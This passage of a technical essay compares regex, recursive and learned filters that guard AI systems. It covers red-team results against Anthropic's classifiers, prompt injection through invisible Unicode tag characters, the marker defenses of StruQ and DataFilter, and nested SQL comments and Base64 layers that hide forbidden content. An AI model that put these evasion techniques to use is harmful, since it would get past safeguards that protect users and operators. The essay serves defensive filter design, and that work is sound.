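Their theorems concern filters outside the model. They don't cover filters that read the model's internal calculations, which developers have started to use.

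### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two learned judges that Anthropic trained to protect its Claude models. The training starts from a "constitution", a list in plain English of permitted kinds of content, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as buying restricted chemicals. A language model writes questions and answers of each kind, and other programs translate and reword them so that the training examples cover many forms of the same meaning. One classifier reads the prompt, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the second classifier estimates whether the full answer will be harmful, and it can stop the answer midway.

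Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part, for an estimated 4,700 hours. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a method that worked on all ten. No method in the 113 reports got answers to every question with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. One seemed to, but only because a fault in the surrounding software sent up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Any output filter could have that fault, whatever patterns it can match.

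The most successful participants mainly reworded questions until they sounded harmless, or got very long answers that scored well with the automatic grader. Learned judges are supposed to recognize reworded requests, so the success of rewording is a weakness, although Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make a product unusable. An improved version that covered only chemical weapons raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked over 95% of attack attempts of kinds not seen in training, while the model alone refused 14%. Those two figures come from an automated test, and people trying to defeat this version might have succeeded more often.

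### Judging the answer together with its prompt

Later tests showed why classifiers that check prompts and answers separately miss some harmful exchanges. According to Cunningham and colleagues, some users scattered a request through a long harmless text. Others had the model answer in a way that made sense only with the prompt, so the output classifier received the equivalent of a bare "yes".

Their solution is an exchange classifier, which checks the answer alongside the prompt repeatedly as the answer is generated. It can recognize that "yes" is a clue when it follows "Does the answer start with U?" It also helps with requests split into scattered pieces, because the answer often puts the pieces together. This roughly approximates the LangSec ideal of a filter that interprets text as the receiver does, but there is no proof that the two interpretations agree.

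The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair, so Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of it, which passed on about 10% of traffic. Many false positives are acceptable at this first stage because a flag only triggers a check by the larger classifier.

In the final system, a linear probe replaces that small classifier. The probe takes numbers the protected model already computes as it writes, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, this takes about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate language model with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. The probe sends 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the final verdict combines both scores.

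The table compares the four systems. A "serious weakness" means a method that got answers to more than five of the eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the old pair | Serious weaknesses found | Attack queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
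| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The drop in cost is certain, but the ranking by robustness is less so. At the old pair's rate, testers would expect to find about four serious weaknesses in 198,000 queries, but they would find one or none by chance about one time in nine. The three newer systems together had 8 in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate, which is better evidence that reading the prompt helps. The tests also protected different models and used partly different questions and rewards. Experts outside the reward program found universal attacks against the third system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

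The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a trial on real traffic in December 2025. United Nations University calls it a false positive rate, but it includes any correct refusals, so the true false positive rate is 0.05% or lower.

### False positives and newer results

An average over all traffic can hide frequent problems in one field. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, switches to a less capable model when its safeguards flag a question. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced changes that cut these switches for biology by about 85% in the company's tests. Questions about symptoms and lab results, among others, should now get through more often. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models, whose customers wanted to rely less on Claude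 partly because of such interruptions.

Training data seems to matter a great deal. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examines probes meant to detect instructions planted in the material a model is working on. A standard probe wrongly flagged a median of 80% of "clean twins", which are matched texts without an attack, and 98% of harmless look-alikes. With twins and look-alikes in the training data, the figures fell to 17% and 11% for applications covered in training. A filter that still flags one harmless look-alike in nine needs a second check.

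Google also uses probes in production with its Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

There is some direct evidence that language models judge meaning more than form. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), researchers asked language models to rate the risk of 49 harmful prompts, each with a string of characters added to mislead a classifier. The models based their ratings on the harmful request and ignored the added characters. Detection ranged from 49% to 96% depending on the model.

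Spelling can still affect a learned judge. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tested a probe on texts that each had one to five small errors, about three on average, of the kind people make on a phone. The probe's ranking of texts by risk hardly changed, but malicious texts fell below the alarm threshold more often than harmless ones rose above it.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* concedes that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defenses. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company paused the general release of new frontier models on November 30, 2026 so that safety measures could keep up.

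### What patterns still do better

Defenders of patterns can accept most of this argument and still use regexes. A finite automaton needs one table lookup per character, far less computation than even a probe. It also works in front of any model, including one whose internal activations the developer can't see.

A regex filter is much easier to predict than a learned judge. A regex for "password" misses "pasword", but anyone who reads the pattern can see that, and it will miss the misspelling every time. When a regex blocks a message, the developer can point to the characters responsible. A learned judge returns a score, and retraining it to fix one mistake may change how it scores other messages.

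Amer and colleagues prove that if a policy forbids infinitely many texts, no general method can tell whether any given filter program blocks them all. Such a method does exist if the filter is a plain regex and a regex or context-free grammar defines the policy.

A regex can exactly match a fixed format, such as an access key with a known prefix and length, and a learned judge would only add cost and uncertainty. But a regex checks only form, so a pattern for Social Security numbers will also match a part number in the same format, and telling the two apart takes context.

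### Checking actions instead of text

Exact enforcement is also possible for AI agents, which act by calling tools, for example to delete a file or send a payment. A monitor can check each call just before it runs. Amer and colleagues show that this makes an undecidable problem easy. No filter can always determine from a program's text whether it will ever delete a file, but a monitor can wait until the program tries, and stop it then. This prevents every deletion and stops only programs that were about to delete a file.

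This works only if the developer lists the forbidden actions in advance and the monitor can see and stop every action. The simplest kind of pattern can compare a call with a list, without recursion or a learned judge.

The method fails when the action is allowed and the harm is in the content. If an agent may send email but must not reveal trade secrets, the monitor has to judge the message before it goes out, with all the difficulties of judging text.

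## Does recursion catch more when text is nested?

Supporters of grammars and of regexes disagree most directly about nested text. If grammars matter in practice, a recursive pattern should catch nested content that a plain regex misses. A flaw in some Java filters for AI systems is a good test of this, because the nesting is easy to see and the company that described the flaw recommended recursion.

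### Invisible characters in Java

Unicode sets aside 128 codes, U+E0000 to U+E007F, for invisible "tag" characters. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* says they were originally meant to mark the language of a text. They now appear in the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales, each of which is a black flag followed by hidden letters ("gbeng" for England). A language model can read tag characters that a person can't see. In AWS's example, an email contains a hidden instruction to delete the inbox, and an AI assistant asked only for a summary may carry it out.

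An input filter can delete these characters, but Java makes this harder than it sounds. Java stores text in units of 16 bits, and a tag character takes two of them, a high half (H) and a low half (L). The two halves form a character only when the L comes directly after the H. Suppose a filter that deletes hidden characters in one pass receives H H L L:

1. The first H has another H after it, so it is a stray half. The filter keeps it.
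2. The second H and the first L form a hidden character. The filter deletes both.
3. The last L has no H left to pair with, so the filter keeps it too.
4. The output is H L, which Java reads as a new hidden character.

If a filter deletes "cat" from "cacatt" in a single pass, the remaining letters form "cat" again. AWS found one-pass code among the solutions that people commonly recommend online, and warns that Java applications are vulnerable "without a recursive function".

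### Four remedies on the same input

AWS's own fix uses a loop, not a recursive function, to repeat the deletion until the text stops changing. It also deletes stray halves. It helps to test these two remedies separately, alongside the original code and a recursive pattern.

| Remedy | What H H L L becomes | Passes | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete each pair, once | H L, a new hidden character | 1 | Regular |
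| Delete whatever a recursive pattern matches, once | Nothing | 1 | Context-free |
| Delete each pair, and repeat until nothing changes | H L, then nothing | 3, the last to confirm | Regular, inside a loop |
| Delete each pair and every stray half, once | Nothing | 1 | Regular |

The recursive pattern is `H(?R)*L` in PCRE's notation, or `HIDDEN = H ARBNO(*HIDDEN) L` in SNOBOL4. It matches an H, any number of complete matches of the same pattern, and an L. On H H L L it starts at the first H, matches the inner pair as a nested copy of itself, and ends at the last L. (Java's own regexes have no recursion, so a developer would need another engine, and it would have to treat the two halves as separate characters.)

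Deleting stray halves works just as well without recursion. After one pass, the text contains only whole characters, none of them hidden. Each remaining high half already has its own low half after it, so no two leftovers can join. A machine applying the rule only has to store which high half it has just read, if any. Unicode has 1,024 possible high halves, so 1,025 states are enough. AWS's code applies this rule inside its loop, so the second pass never finds anything to delete.

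Deleting stray halves also covers a case that the recursive pattern misses. Given H H L, the recursive pattern deletes the pair and leaves an H at the end. If the program later appends text that begins with an L, the two halves form a hidden character. Deleting the leftover H beforehand prevents this.

AWS's Python version makes a single pass, because Python stores each character as one unit and does not join the halves of a split character. It still deletes stray halves, since many models can rejoin two adjacent halves. AWS warns that removal can't stop every trick with split characters and recommends further defenses.

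This does little harm to ordinary text. The Scottish flag emoji turns into a plain black flag, and stray halves are rare unless a program has cut an emoji in two. The published Java code has an unrelated bug that the Python version doesn't. It checks only the last 16 bits of each character's code for stray halves, so it also deletes 2,048 rare Chinese characters, from U+2D800 to U+2DFFF.

### Why repeated deletion produces brackets

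If H stands for an opening bracket and L for a closing one, H H L L is "(())". Repeated deletion erases a text completely if and only if the text is properly nested.

If repeatedly deleting "()" from a text leaves nothing, the text is properly nested. Reversing the deletions rebuilds the text from nothing by inserting one "()" at a time, and inserting "()" anywhere in a properly nested text leaves it properly nested.

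Now suppose a text is properly nested and not empty. Its first closing bracket must come directly after an opening one, because only opening brackets come before it. Deleting this "()" leaves a shorter text that is still properly nested, so repeating the step eventually leaves nothing.

This flaw leads to the kind of language that recursive patterns are for, because properly nested brackets form a context-free language that no finite automaton recognizes. But a filter only has to produce text without hidden characters, not recognize the texts that disappear, and a very small automaton can check whether a text contains "H directly followed by L".

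Repeating the deletion also takes more time, because each layer needs another pass. For a text of 50,000 H's followed by 50,000 L's, the filter needs 50,000 passes and reads about 2.5 billion units, compared with 100,000 for a single pass. A developer who has to delete pairs but keep stray halves can avoid this with a stack. The program copies the text one unit at a time, and whenever the next unit would complete a hidden character with the last one copied, it drops both. This gives the same result as the loop and reads each unit once.

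### Blocking needs no recursion

A blocking filter can use the plain pattern `HL`, however deeply the text is nested. Deletion can join two halves into a new hidden character only if the text already contains a hidden character to delete. In H H L L, that character is the middle pair, and a filter that blocks at the first match doesn't need to check the outer halves.

The argument works for any forbidden string and any list of them. Nesting causes trouble here only because the filter edits the text after checking it.

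Blocking also rejects every message with a Welsh flag. AWS suggests blocking through "denied topics", which a customer defines with a description and sample phrases, and advises testing them for false positives. (The samples for one of its two topics mistakenly use codes for characters between U+E0120 and U+E017F, which are outside the range in the topic's definition.) A regex seems better suited than a description to matching a range of character codes, because the range is an exact condition.

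Ordinary software has the same flaw often enough that the code scanner CodeQL has a rule for finding it. Its *Incomplete multi-character sanitization* recommends using a well-tested library first. Failing that, it suggests repeating the replacement until nothing changes, or rewriting the regex to match single characters. Deleting single characters is safe because joining the remaining ones can't create a character that wasn't there. But it can remove too much. A filter that deletes every "<" and ">" to get rid of HTML tags also turns "3 < 5" into "3  5".

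### The theory of iterated insertion

Mathematicians have studied this process in reverse, as insertion. Inserting *z* into *xy* gives *xzy*, and iterated insertion repeats this any number of times. Lila Kari's *Insertion operations* gives an example with brackets. Starting from the empty text and "()", repeatedly inserting "()" produces all properly nested texts, so iterated insertion can turn a finite list of strings into a language that is not regular.

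Unlike regular languages, context-free languages are closed under iterated insertion, so repeatedly inserting strings from one into strings from another always produces a context-free language. If a context-free grammar describes what a filter deletes, another therefore describes all the texts that repeated filtering deletes completely. Recursive patterns can always describe these texts, although the hidden characters didn't require them.

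For a longer string, the recursive pattern needs a self-reference in every gap. This one matches "cat" with any number of further cats nested inside it:

`c(?R)*a(?R)*t`

It deletes all of "cacatt" in one pass.

David Haussler's *Insertion languages* (1983) adds insertion and iterated insertion to the ordinary operations of regular expressions. The resulting patterns can describe every regular language and the language of properly nested brackets, but not every context-free language. Haussler proved that no general method can tell whether such a pattern matches every text, or whether an ordinary regex describes the same language. A developer who writes an elaborate pattern may therefore never find out whether an ordinary regex would have been enough. However, an algorithm can test whether two finite lists of strings produce the same language under iterated insertion.

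Could a developer replace "repeat until nothing changes" with a fixed number of rounds? For hidden characters, no fixed number is enough, because the nesting can always go one level deeper. *Undecidability of Adjacent Equality for Insertion, Shuffle, and Crossover Language Operations* (2026) gives a short proof of an older result about the general question. Suppose a context-free grammar describes the original texts and a regex describes the material that somebody may insert, one piece per round. No general method can tell whether there is a number of rounds after which further insertions produce nothing new. The proof goes like this:

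1. Take any context-free grammar that allows the empty text. Let the original texts be rows of blocks separated by the sign #, where each block fits the grammar. Let the inserted material be any text without a #.
2. One insertion changes only one block. After *k* rounds, at most *k* blocks can fail to fit the grammar.
3. If the grammar describes every possible text, no block ever fails to fit, and insertion produces nothing new. If the grammar leaves out some text, each round allows one more block that doesn't fit, and the process never settles.
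4. So a method that answered the question about rounds could also tell whether a grammar describes every text. The halting problem rules that out.

Kari also has results on deletion. In one pass over "aababa", a filter that deletes "aba" can leave either "aab" or "aba", depending on which copy it removes. A regex engine that searches from the left deletes the first copy and leaves "aba", the string it was supposed to remove.

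Kari (2010), in *Deletion operations*, reports that deleting strings one at a time, any number of times, from the texts of a regular language always gives a regular language, even if the list of deleted strings is very complex. Context-free languages lack this property. For example, a context-free grammar can describe texts made of blocks, each with some number of a's, a #, and twice as many b's, such as `a#bbaa#bbbb`. If a filter keeps deleting "ba", the b's of one block cancel the a's of the next, and this text becomes `a##bbbb`. When a text starts with a single a and its blocks cancel completely in this way, a text with *n* #'s ends in 2<sup>*n*</sup> b's, a pattern no context-free grammar can describe. A removal filter can therefore turn text that a context-free grammar describes into text that none can, which makes the next program's check harder.

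### Markers inside a prompt

Some AI systems use removal filters to protect the boundary between instructions and data. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that puts reserved markers around the developer's instruction and the user's data so that the model can tell them apart. If the data contained a copy of a marker, the model might treat the text after it as a new instruction. So a filter deletes the marker strings from the data, along with any two hash signs in a row, because the researchers found that these could pass for a marker.

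The filter repeats plain string replacements until a pass changes nothing. It must eventually stop because every pass that changes the text shortens it. The resulting text contains no markers, however deeply they were nested. A recursive pattern could do this in one pass, but it would need a self-reference between the characters of every marker, and the loop is much easier to read. Blocking any file that contains a marker would be simpler still, but two hash signs also begin a heading in Markdown, so it would reject many harmless files.

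Attacks that copied the markers exactly worked 96% of the time on an unprotected Llama model and never on the protected one. Chen and colleagues credit both the filter and training that teaches the model to ignore instructions in the data. The training matters because the filter misses slight variants of the markers. With the training, even the most successful variant worked only 1% of the time. A recursive pattern for the exact markers would have missed those variants too.

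Instructions planted in data don't need markers. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a language model to delete such instructions while keeping the rest of the data. On average over several benchmarks, the success rate of attacks fell from over 40% to about 2%, and the protected models lost about 1% of their usefulness. When the data is JSON, the program goes through it recursively and filters each key and value. The recursive parser finds the pieces of text, and the trained model decides what to delete from them.

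### Comments that nest

Recursion has an advantage when the receiver, not the filter, discards nested material. In SQL, the database ignores comments written between `/*` and `*/`. PostgreSQL and Vertica let these comments contain other comments. Vertica's *Comments* explains that this lets a programmer comment out a large block of code that already contains comments.

Suppose that a model writes queries for PostgreSQL, and an output filter has to block any command to delete a table. The model writes this:

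`DROP /* old /* draft */ notes */ TABLE customers`

PostgreSQL counts the comment marks to track how deeply the comments are nested. The depth rises to one, then two, falls back to one after "draft", and reaches zero after "notes". PostgreSQL discards everything between the outermost marks and reads `DROP TABLE customers`.

A filter can allow for a comment between the two words. Here is a pattern for one comment without recursion, followed by a recursive one:

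```
/\*(?:[^*]|\*(?!/))*\*/

/\*(?:[^*/]|\*(?!/)|/(?!\*)|(?R))*\*/
```

The piece `\*(?!/)` matches an asterisk only if the next character is not a slash. The flat pattern therefore ends at the first `*/`, after "draft". The next word is "notes" instead of "TABLE", so the filter finds no forbidden command and passes the query. The recursive pattern reads the inner comment as a copy of itself and continues to the second `*/`, so the filter finds "TABLE" and blocks the query. To use the recursive pattern inside a longer one, a developer replaces `(?R)` with a reference to the comment part alone:

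`DROP(?:\s|(/\*(?:[^*/]|\*(?!/)|/(?!\*)|(?1))*\*/))+TABLE`

A blocking filter could also use a looser regex, `DROP\s*/\*.*\*/\s*TABLE`, which lets anything stand between the first comment mark and the last. It catches the nested query, but it also blocks this harmless line, which deletes an index and creates a table:

`DROP /* old */ INDEX i; CREATE /* new */ TABLE t`

In this example, recursion gives fewer false positives than the loose regex and fewer misses than the flat one. If the filter limits the nesting depth, a longer regex without recursion can do the same.

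A loop can also replace the recursion. The filter puts a space in place of every comment that contains no other comment, and repeats this until the text stops changing. The first pass removes "draft", so the outer comment no longer contains another. The second pass leaves only the command, which a plain regex finds. Each pass uses a regular pattern, but the shrinking text serves as memory between passes, so the loop can handle nesting of any depth.

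According to the PostgreSQL notes in *Lexical Structure*, the database in effect replaces a comment with whitespace. A comment can therefore separate "DROP" from "TABLE", but a comment inside "DROP" breaks the command, because `DR/* x */OP` becomes "DR OP".

Other receivers close the gap, as the crossword site does when it deletes the notes to the editor. A filter that reads "umb(see 4 down (old clue))rella" before the site removes the note has to allow for one between any two letters. With the NOTE pattern from the second section, the SNOBOL4 version is:

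```
GAP  = ARBNO(NOTE)
WORD = 'u' GAP 'm' GAP 'b' GAP 'r' GAP 'e' GAP 'l' GAP 'l' GAP 'a'
```

After matching "umb", the filter matches the whole nested note as a gap and goes on to "rella". If it treated the first closing bracket as the end of the note, the next character would be another closing bracket instead of an "r", and it would miss the answer. The filter doesn't need to match notes at all if it can run after they are removed.

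### When recursion is the wrong choice

Recursive matching is right only if the program that receives the text also allows nested comments. C doesn't, so a comment ends at the first `*/` and everything after it is code. A filter that counted opening and closing marks would skip some of that code if the comment contained an extra `/*`. Meskes explains in *pgsql*, a notice of a change to PostgreSQL's source code, that C and SQL comments look much alike but need separate parsing. The change was to a tool for C programs that contain SQL, so one file can contain both comments that nest and comments that don't.

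Documentation is not always a reliable guide to whether comments nest. According to the 2004 manual for a test version of PostgreSQL, block comments could not nest in PL/pgSQL, the database's language for stored functions. DeSoi (2004) reported in *docs correction (8.0 beta)* that the command `select /* /* nested */ */ 1;` ran without trouble and that the source code seemed to support nesting. That command is ordinary SQL, so it doesn't settle how PL/pgSQL behaved. Still, a developer who applied the manual's sentence to SQL would have written the flat pattern and missed nested comments.

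Quotation marks complicate parsing further, because `/*` inside a quoted string doesn't start a comment and an apostrophe inside a comment doesn't start a string. An Apache SQL test file checks the apostrophe rule with a deeply nested comment that contains a single apostrophe. An SQL filter has to apply all these rules together correctly, which is a good reason to use the database's own parser instead of a handwritten recursive pattern.

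### Evidence from AI traffic

The case for recursion on nested text rests more on worked examples like these than on measurements. AWS demonstrates its flaw on a single string of four units and reports no tests on real traffic. In their main results, Chen and colleagues evaluate how well their filter and training work together, but do not compare the loop with a recursive pattern. Wang and colleagues compare their filter mainly with other learned and prompt-based defenses, and Geada's small test for Red Hat compared regexes with a trained classifier.

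A direct comparison would run a flat pattern, a loop and a recursive pattern on the same prompts and answers, and count the misses and false positives of each. It would also have to count how often those prompts and answers contain nested text, and how often the receiver discards it. If nested text is rare, even a perfect recursive pattern will catch very little that a flat one misses.

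## Does recursion help with encoded text?

Brackets and comments leave a forbidden word readable, but Base64 turns "secret" into `c2VjcmV0`, and a second round turns that into `YzJWamNtVjA=`.

Recursive patterns don't help with encoded text, although people also call such text nested and some scanners offer "recursive decoding". A recursive pattern matches smaller instances of the same structure inside the text, and the inner layers of an encoded text aren't visible until something decodes them.

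### Base64 from the bits up

A computer stores an ordinary letter as one byte, or eight bits. Base64 splits these bits into groups of six and writes one character for each group. Six bits have 64 possible values. Capital letters stand for 0 to 25, lowercase letters for 26 to 51, digits for 52 to 61, and "+" and "/" for 62 and 63. Lourenço's *Base64* gives this table and an encoder written for the verification tool Why3.

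Three bytes have 24 bits, which is exactly four groups, so three letters become four characters:

```
letters    s         e         c
bytes      01110011  01100101  01100011
groups     011100  110110  010101  100011
values     28      54      21      35
Base64     c       2       V       j
```

The other half of the word, "ret", becomes `cmV0`. If one or two bytes remain at the end of the text, the encoder fills the last group with zeros and adds "=" signs to complete the four characters.

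Base64's use of 64 characters is a compromise. According to *Faster Base64 Encoding and Decoding Using AVX2 Instructions* (2017), only about 90 characters are generally safe to use in web pages and take a single byte in UTF-8, the usual encoding of those pages. 64 is the largest power of two below 90.

### Finding an encoded word with a plain regex

A word can start at the first, second or third byte of a three-byte group, and each position gives different characters:

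| Text | Bytes before "secret" | Base64 | Part that gives the word away |
|---|---|---|---|
| my secret | 3 | `bXkgc2VjcmV0` | `c2VjcmV0` |
| the secret | 4 | `dGhlIHNlY3JldA==` | `NlY3Jld` |
| a secret | 2 | `YSBzZWNyZXQ=` | `zZWNyZX` |

Adding three bytes before "secret" doesn't change its Base64 pattern, so three patterns cover every position. The regex `c2VjcmV0|NlY3Jld|zZWNyZX` therefore finds "secret" anywhere in a Base64 text without a decoder.

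YARA, a tool that malware researchers use to search files for patterns, does this automatically. According to VirusTotal's *Text patterns*, when a rule's author adds `base64` after a string, YARA searches for the string's three encoded forms. *Base64 modifier in YARA* (wxsBSD, 2019) shows YARA finding all three forms of "This program cannot" in a small test file. The Base64 encoding of any text that contains the string must contain one of the three forms, according to a comment in the source code of YARA-X, the newer version of the tool.

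A match doesn't guarantee that the encoded text contains the word. In the encoding of "the secret", the character just before `NlY3Jld` combines two bits of the space with the first four bits of the "s". Because that character changes with whatever comes before the word, the pattern leaves it out and loses those four bits. The pattern also loses the last two bits of the "t", which share a character with whatever follows the word. As a result, `NlY3Jld` also matches the encoding of "the cecrew". VirusTotal reports the same fault in YARA 4, where the pattern for "This program cannot" could match "Dhis program cannow", and says that YARA-X has fixed it.

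A regex can avoid the fault by listing the characters that may come at the edges:

`[HXn3]NlY3Jld[A-P]`

Only four characters can precede `NlY3Jld` if the encoded word starts with "s", and only sixteen can follow it if the word ends with "t".

Such near misses hardly matter for a long phrase, but they are more of a problem for short words, whose encoded forms turn up by chance. The forms of "cat" are `Y2F0`, `Nhd` and `jYX`. A medium-sized photograph produces about a million characters when encoded in Base64, and a million random Base64 characters should contain about eight accidental matches.

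Capital letters need care as well. Making the regex case-insensitive would be a mistake, since "c" and "C" stand for different values in Base64. YARA refuses to combine its case-insensitive setting with `base64`, and VirusTotal's page also rules out regexes. But these are limits of the tool. Changing a letter's case changes one bit, and in this word every such bit falls into a different Base64 character. When "secret" starts a group, the following regex matches all 64 ways of capitalizing it:

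`[cU][20]V[jD][cU][mk]V[0U]`

### Encodings as finite-state translations

The trick works for more than single words. A finite-state transducer is a finite automaton that also writes output as it reads. *Certified Symbolic Transducer with Applications in String Solving* (Kan, 2025) gives an example of one that swaps capital and small letters, turning "bigSMALL" into "BIGsmall".

A Base64 decoder is a transducer too. Its state is whatever bits it has read but not yet used. Given `c2Vj`, it works like this:

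1. It reads "c" and stores the six bits 011100.
2. It reads "2", which brings the total to twelve bits. The first eight make an "s", which it writes, and it stores the other four.
3. It reads "V" and has ten bits. It writes "e" and stores two.
4. It reads "j" and has exactly eight bits. It writes "c" and stores nothing.

A Base64 decoder can be holding zero, two, four or six bits between characters, which gives 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 states, plus a few more for the "=" signs. A hexadecimal decoder needs 17 states. ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, needs one.

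Now connect the decoder to an automaton that looks for "secret", which has seven states, and throw away the decoded text once the automaton has read it. The pair is a single finite automaton with at most 85 × 7 = 595 states. It reads Base64 and answers whether the hidden text contains the word. The same construction works for any regular pattern, so if a regex can describe what is forbidden, another regex can describe its Base64 form. (If the encoded piece can begin anywhere in a message, the automaton has to follow several possible starting points at once, but their number is fixed.)

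Kan starts from the encoder's side, building an automaton that recognizes every output a transducer can produce from a regular language, and checks the construction with the proof assistant Isabelle. Because Unicode has 1.1 million code points, Kan's machines use ranges such as "any letter from a to z" instead of a separate rule for each character.

A filter doesn't need recursion to handle layers of encoding as long as the number of layers is fixed. D'Antoni and Veanes (2017), in *The power of symbolic automata and transducers*, explain that one transducer can do the work of two run in sequence. To find "secret" in text encoded with ROT13, then hexadecimal, then Base64, an automaton needs at most 85 × 17 × 1 × 7 = 10,115 states and no stack.

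It would be a bad way to build a filter, though. Each further layer of Base64 multiplies the number of states by up to 85, and three kinds of encoding can form 27 different sequences at three layers and 59,049 at ten. Running the decoders one after another avoids both problems, since each keeps its own small table.

D’Antoni and Veanes also describe a test that filter writers could use. The algorithm takes a text-cleaning program written as a transducer and decides whether running it twice always gives the same result as running it once. The one-pass Java filter for hidden characters would have failed this test.

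### When the number of layers has no limit

Suppose a filter has to recognize "secret" under any number of Base64 layers. The first three texts in this language are `secret`, `c2VjcmV0` and `YzJWamNtVjA=`. The lengths of the texts are 6, 8, 12, 16, 24, 32, 44, 60, 80, 108 and so on, growing by about a third with each layer.

No context-free grammar describes this language, and the lengths are enough to prove it:

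1. A grammar has finitely many symbols. When it produces a long enough text, some symbol must therefore turn up again inside the text that it is producing.
2. The grammar can repeat the steps between the two occurrences as often as it likes. By a standard theorem, the pumping lemma, we can choose them so that each repetition adds the same number of characters, *d*, which is at least one.
3. The language must then contain texts of length *n*, *n* + *d*, *n* + 2*d* and so on forever.
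4. The gaps between the lengths of our texts keep growing and eventually exceed *d*. So there is no such grammar.

A strictly context-free pattern, however cleverly written, cannot recognize this language. A SNOBOL4 pattern could, but only by calling a decoder.

The proof agrees with a more general result. Kutrib, Malcher and colleagues (2022), in *Computational and Descriptional Power of Nondeterministic Iterated Uniform Finite-State Transducers*, study machines that repeatedly run the same finite-state translation over a text. These machines never change the text's length, but they can write blanks where a decoder would shorten it. With a fixed number of passes, they recognize only regular languages. If the number of passes can grow with the logarithm of the text's length, they can recognize some languages that are not context-free.

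In a simple example, a machine makes repeated passes over a row of a's, each time checking that their number is even and blanking out every second one. Eight a's become four, then two, then one, and the machine accepts. Twelve become six, then three, and the machine rejects the row because three is odd. It accepts exactly those rows whose length is a power of two. No context-free grammar can describe this set, because the gaps between powers of two keep growing.

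Kutrib and colleagues also prove that if such machines can guess and make as many passes as they need, they recognize all context-sensitive languages. A very weak machine run in a loop can therefore recognize many languages that a machine with a single stack cannot.

Matching unlimited layers of encoding does not always require recursion. Percent encoding, which web addresses use, writes "s" as `%73` and the percent sign itself as `%25`. Encoding `%73` again gives `%2573`, and a third round gives `%252573`. The regex `%(?:25)*73` matches the letter at every depth. The kind of pattern a filter needs therefore depends on what each layer does to the text, not on nesting alone.

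### How deep the layers can go

Base64 lengthens a text by a third at each layer, which limits the depth in practice. A text of 100 characters passes a million at the 32nd layer. The limits for other encodings vary enormously:

| Encoding | What each layer adds | Layers before 100 characters reach a million |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | A third of the length | 32 |
| Hexadecimal | The whole length again | 14 |
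| Percent encoding of every character | Twice the length | 9 |
| Percent encoding of percent signs only | Two characters for each sign | About 500,000, if there is one sign |

ROT13 adds nothing, but its second layer undoes the first.

Decoding every layer of Base64 takes little computation. Each layer is three quarters as long as the one around it, so fully decoding a text of a million characters means reading at most about four million in all. Repeatedly encoded percent signs can take far more. If each pass removes only two characters from a text of a million, the decoder makes about 500,000 passes and reads some 250 billion characters. A filter that decodes in a loop should therefore limit the number of passes or the total work.

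Repeated Base64 encoding also produces a recognizable beginning. After ten layers, every text starts with `Vm0w`, provided that each layer uses the standard alphabet and encodes the whole text. The first character of each new layer depends only on the first six bits of the layer inside it, and repeated encoding always leads to "V", whatever the original text. The next characters settle in the same way, and "Vm0" encodes to exactly "Vm0w". A four-character regex can therefore detect heavily wrapped text without decoding it. About one in 17 million ordinary Base64 texts would start that way by chance if their characters were random.

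### Scanners that decode and scan again

Tools that search program code for leaked passwords and access keys have had this problem for years, and several of them solve it with a loop. In Gitleaks, an open-source scanner, the loop works roughly as follows:

1. Find the pieces of the text that look like percent encoding, hexadecimal or Base64.
2. Decode each piece, and keep the result if it consists of printable ASCII characters.
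3. Put the result in place of the encoded piece, and search the new text with the usual regexes.
4. Repeat until there is nothing new to decode, or until the number of passes reaches a limit that the user has set.

The Gitleaks source code puts decoded text back in place rather than scanning each piece separately, so a rule can match something that begins in plain text and ends in the decoded part, such as `password = ` followed by an encoded password. The program records where each piece came from, so it can still report the correct location in the original file.

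Gitleaks' documentation calls this recursive decoding, but the recursion is in the program. Its search patterns are Go regexes, which support neither recursion nor back-references. A scanner can therefore follow any number of layers with search patterns that are regular expressions in the strict sense.

The check for printable characters also helps when text is valid in more than one encoding. The hexadecimal form of "secret" is `736563726574`, which is also valid Base64. Decoding it as Base64 gives bytes that are not readable text, so Gitleaks would discard that interpretation. The check would also discard encoded Russian or Chinese, which is a minor problem when looking for access keys but a serious one when filtering messages to a chatbot.

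Gitleaks takes other shortcuts that work better for keys than for words. It ignores Base64 of fewer than 16 characters and hexadecimal of fewer than 32, so it would never decode `c2VjcmV0`. To save time, it also skips strings that lack certain characters typical of Base64. This misses an estimated 1% of encoded data, according to a comment in the source code.

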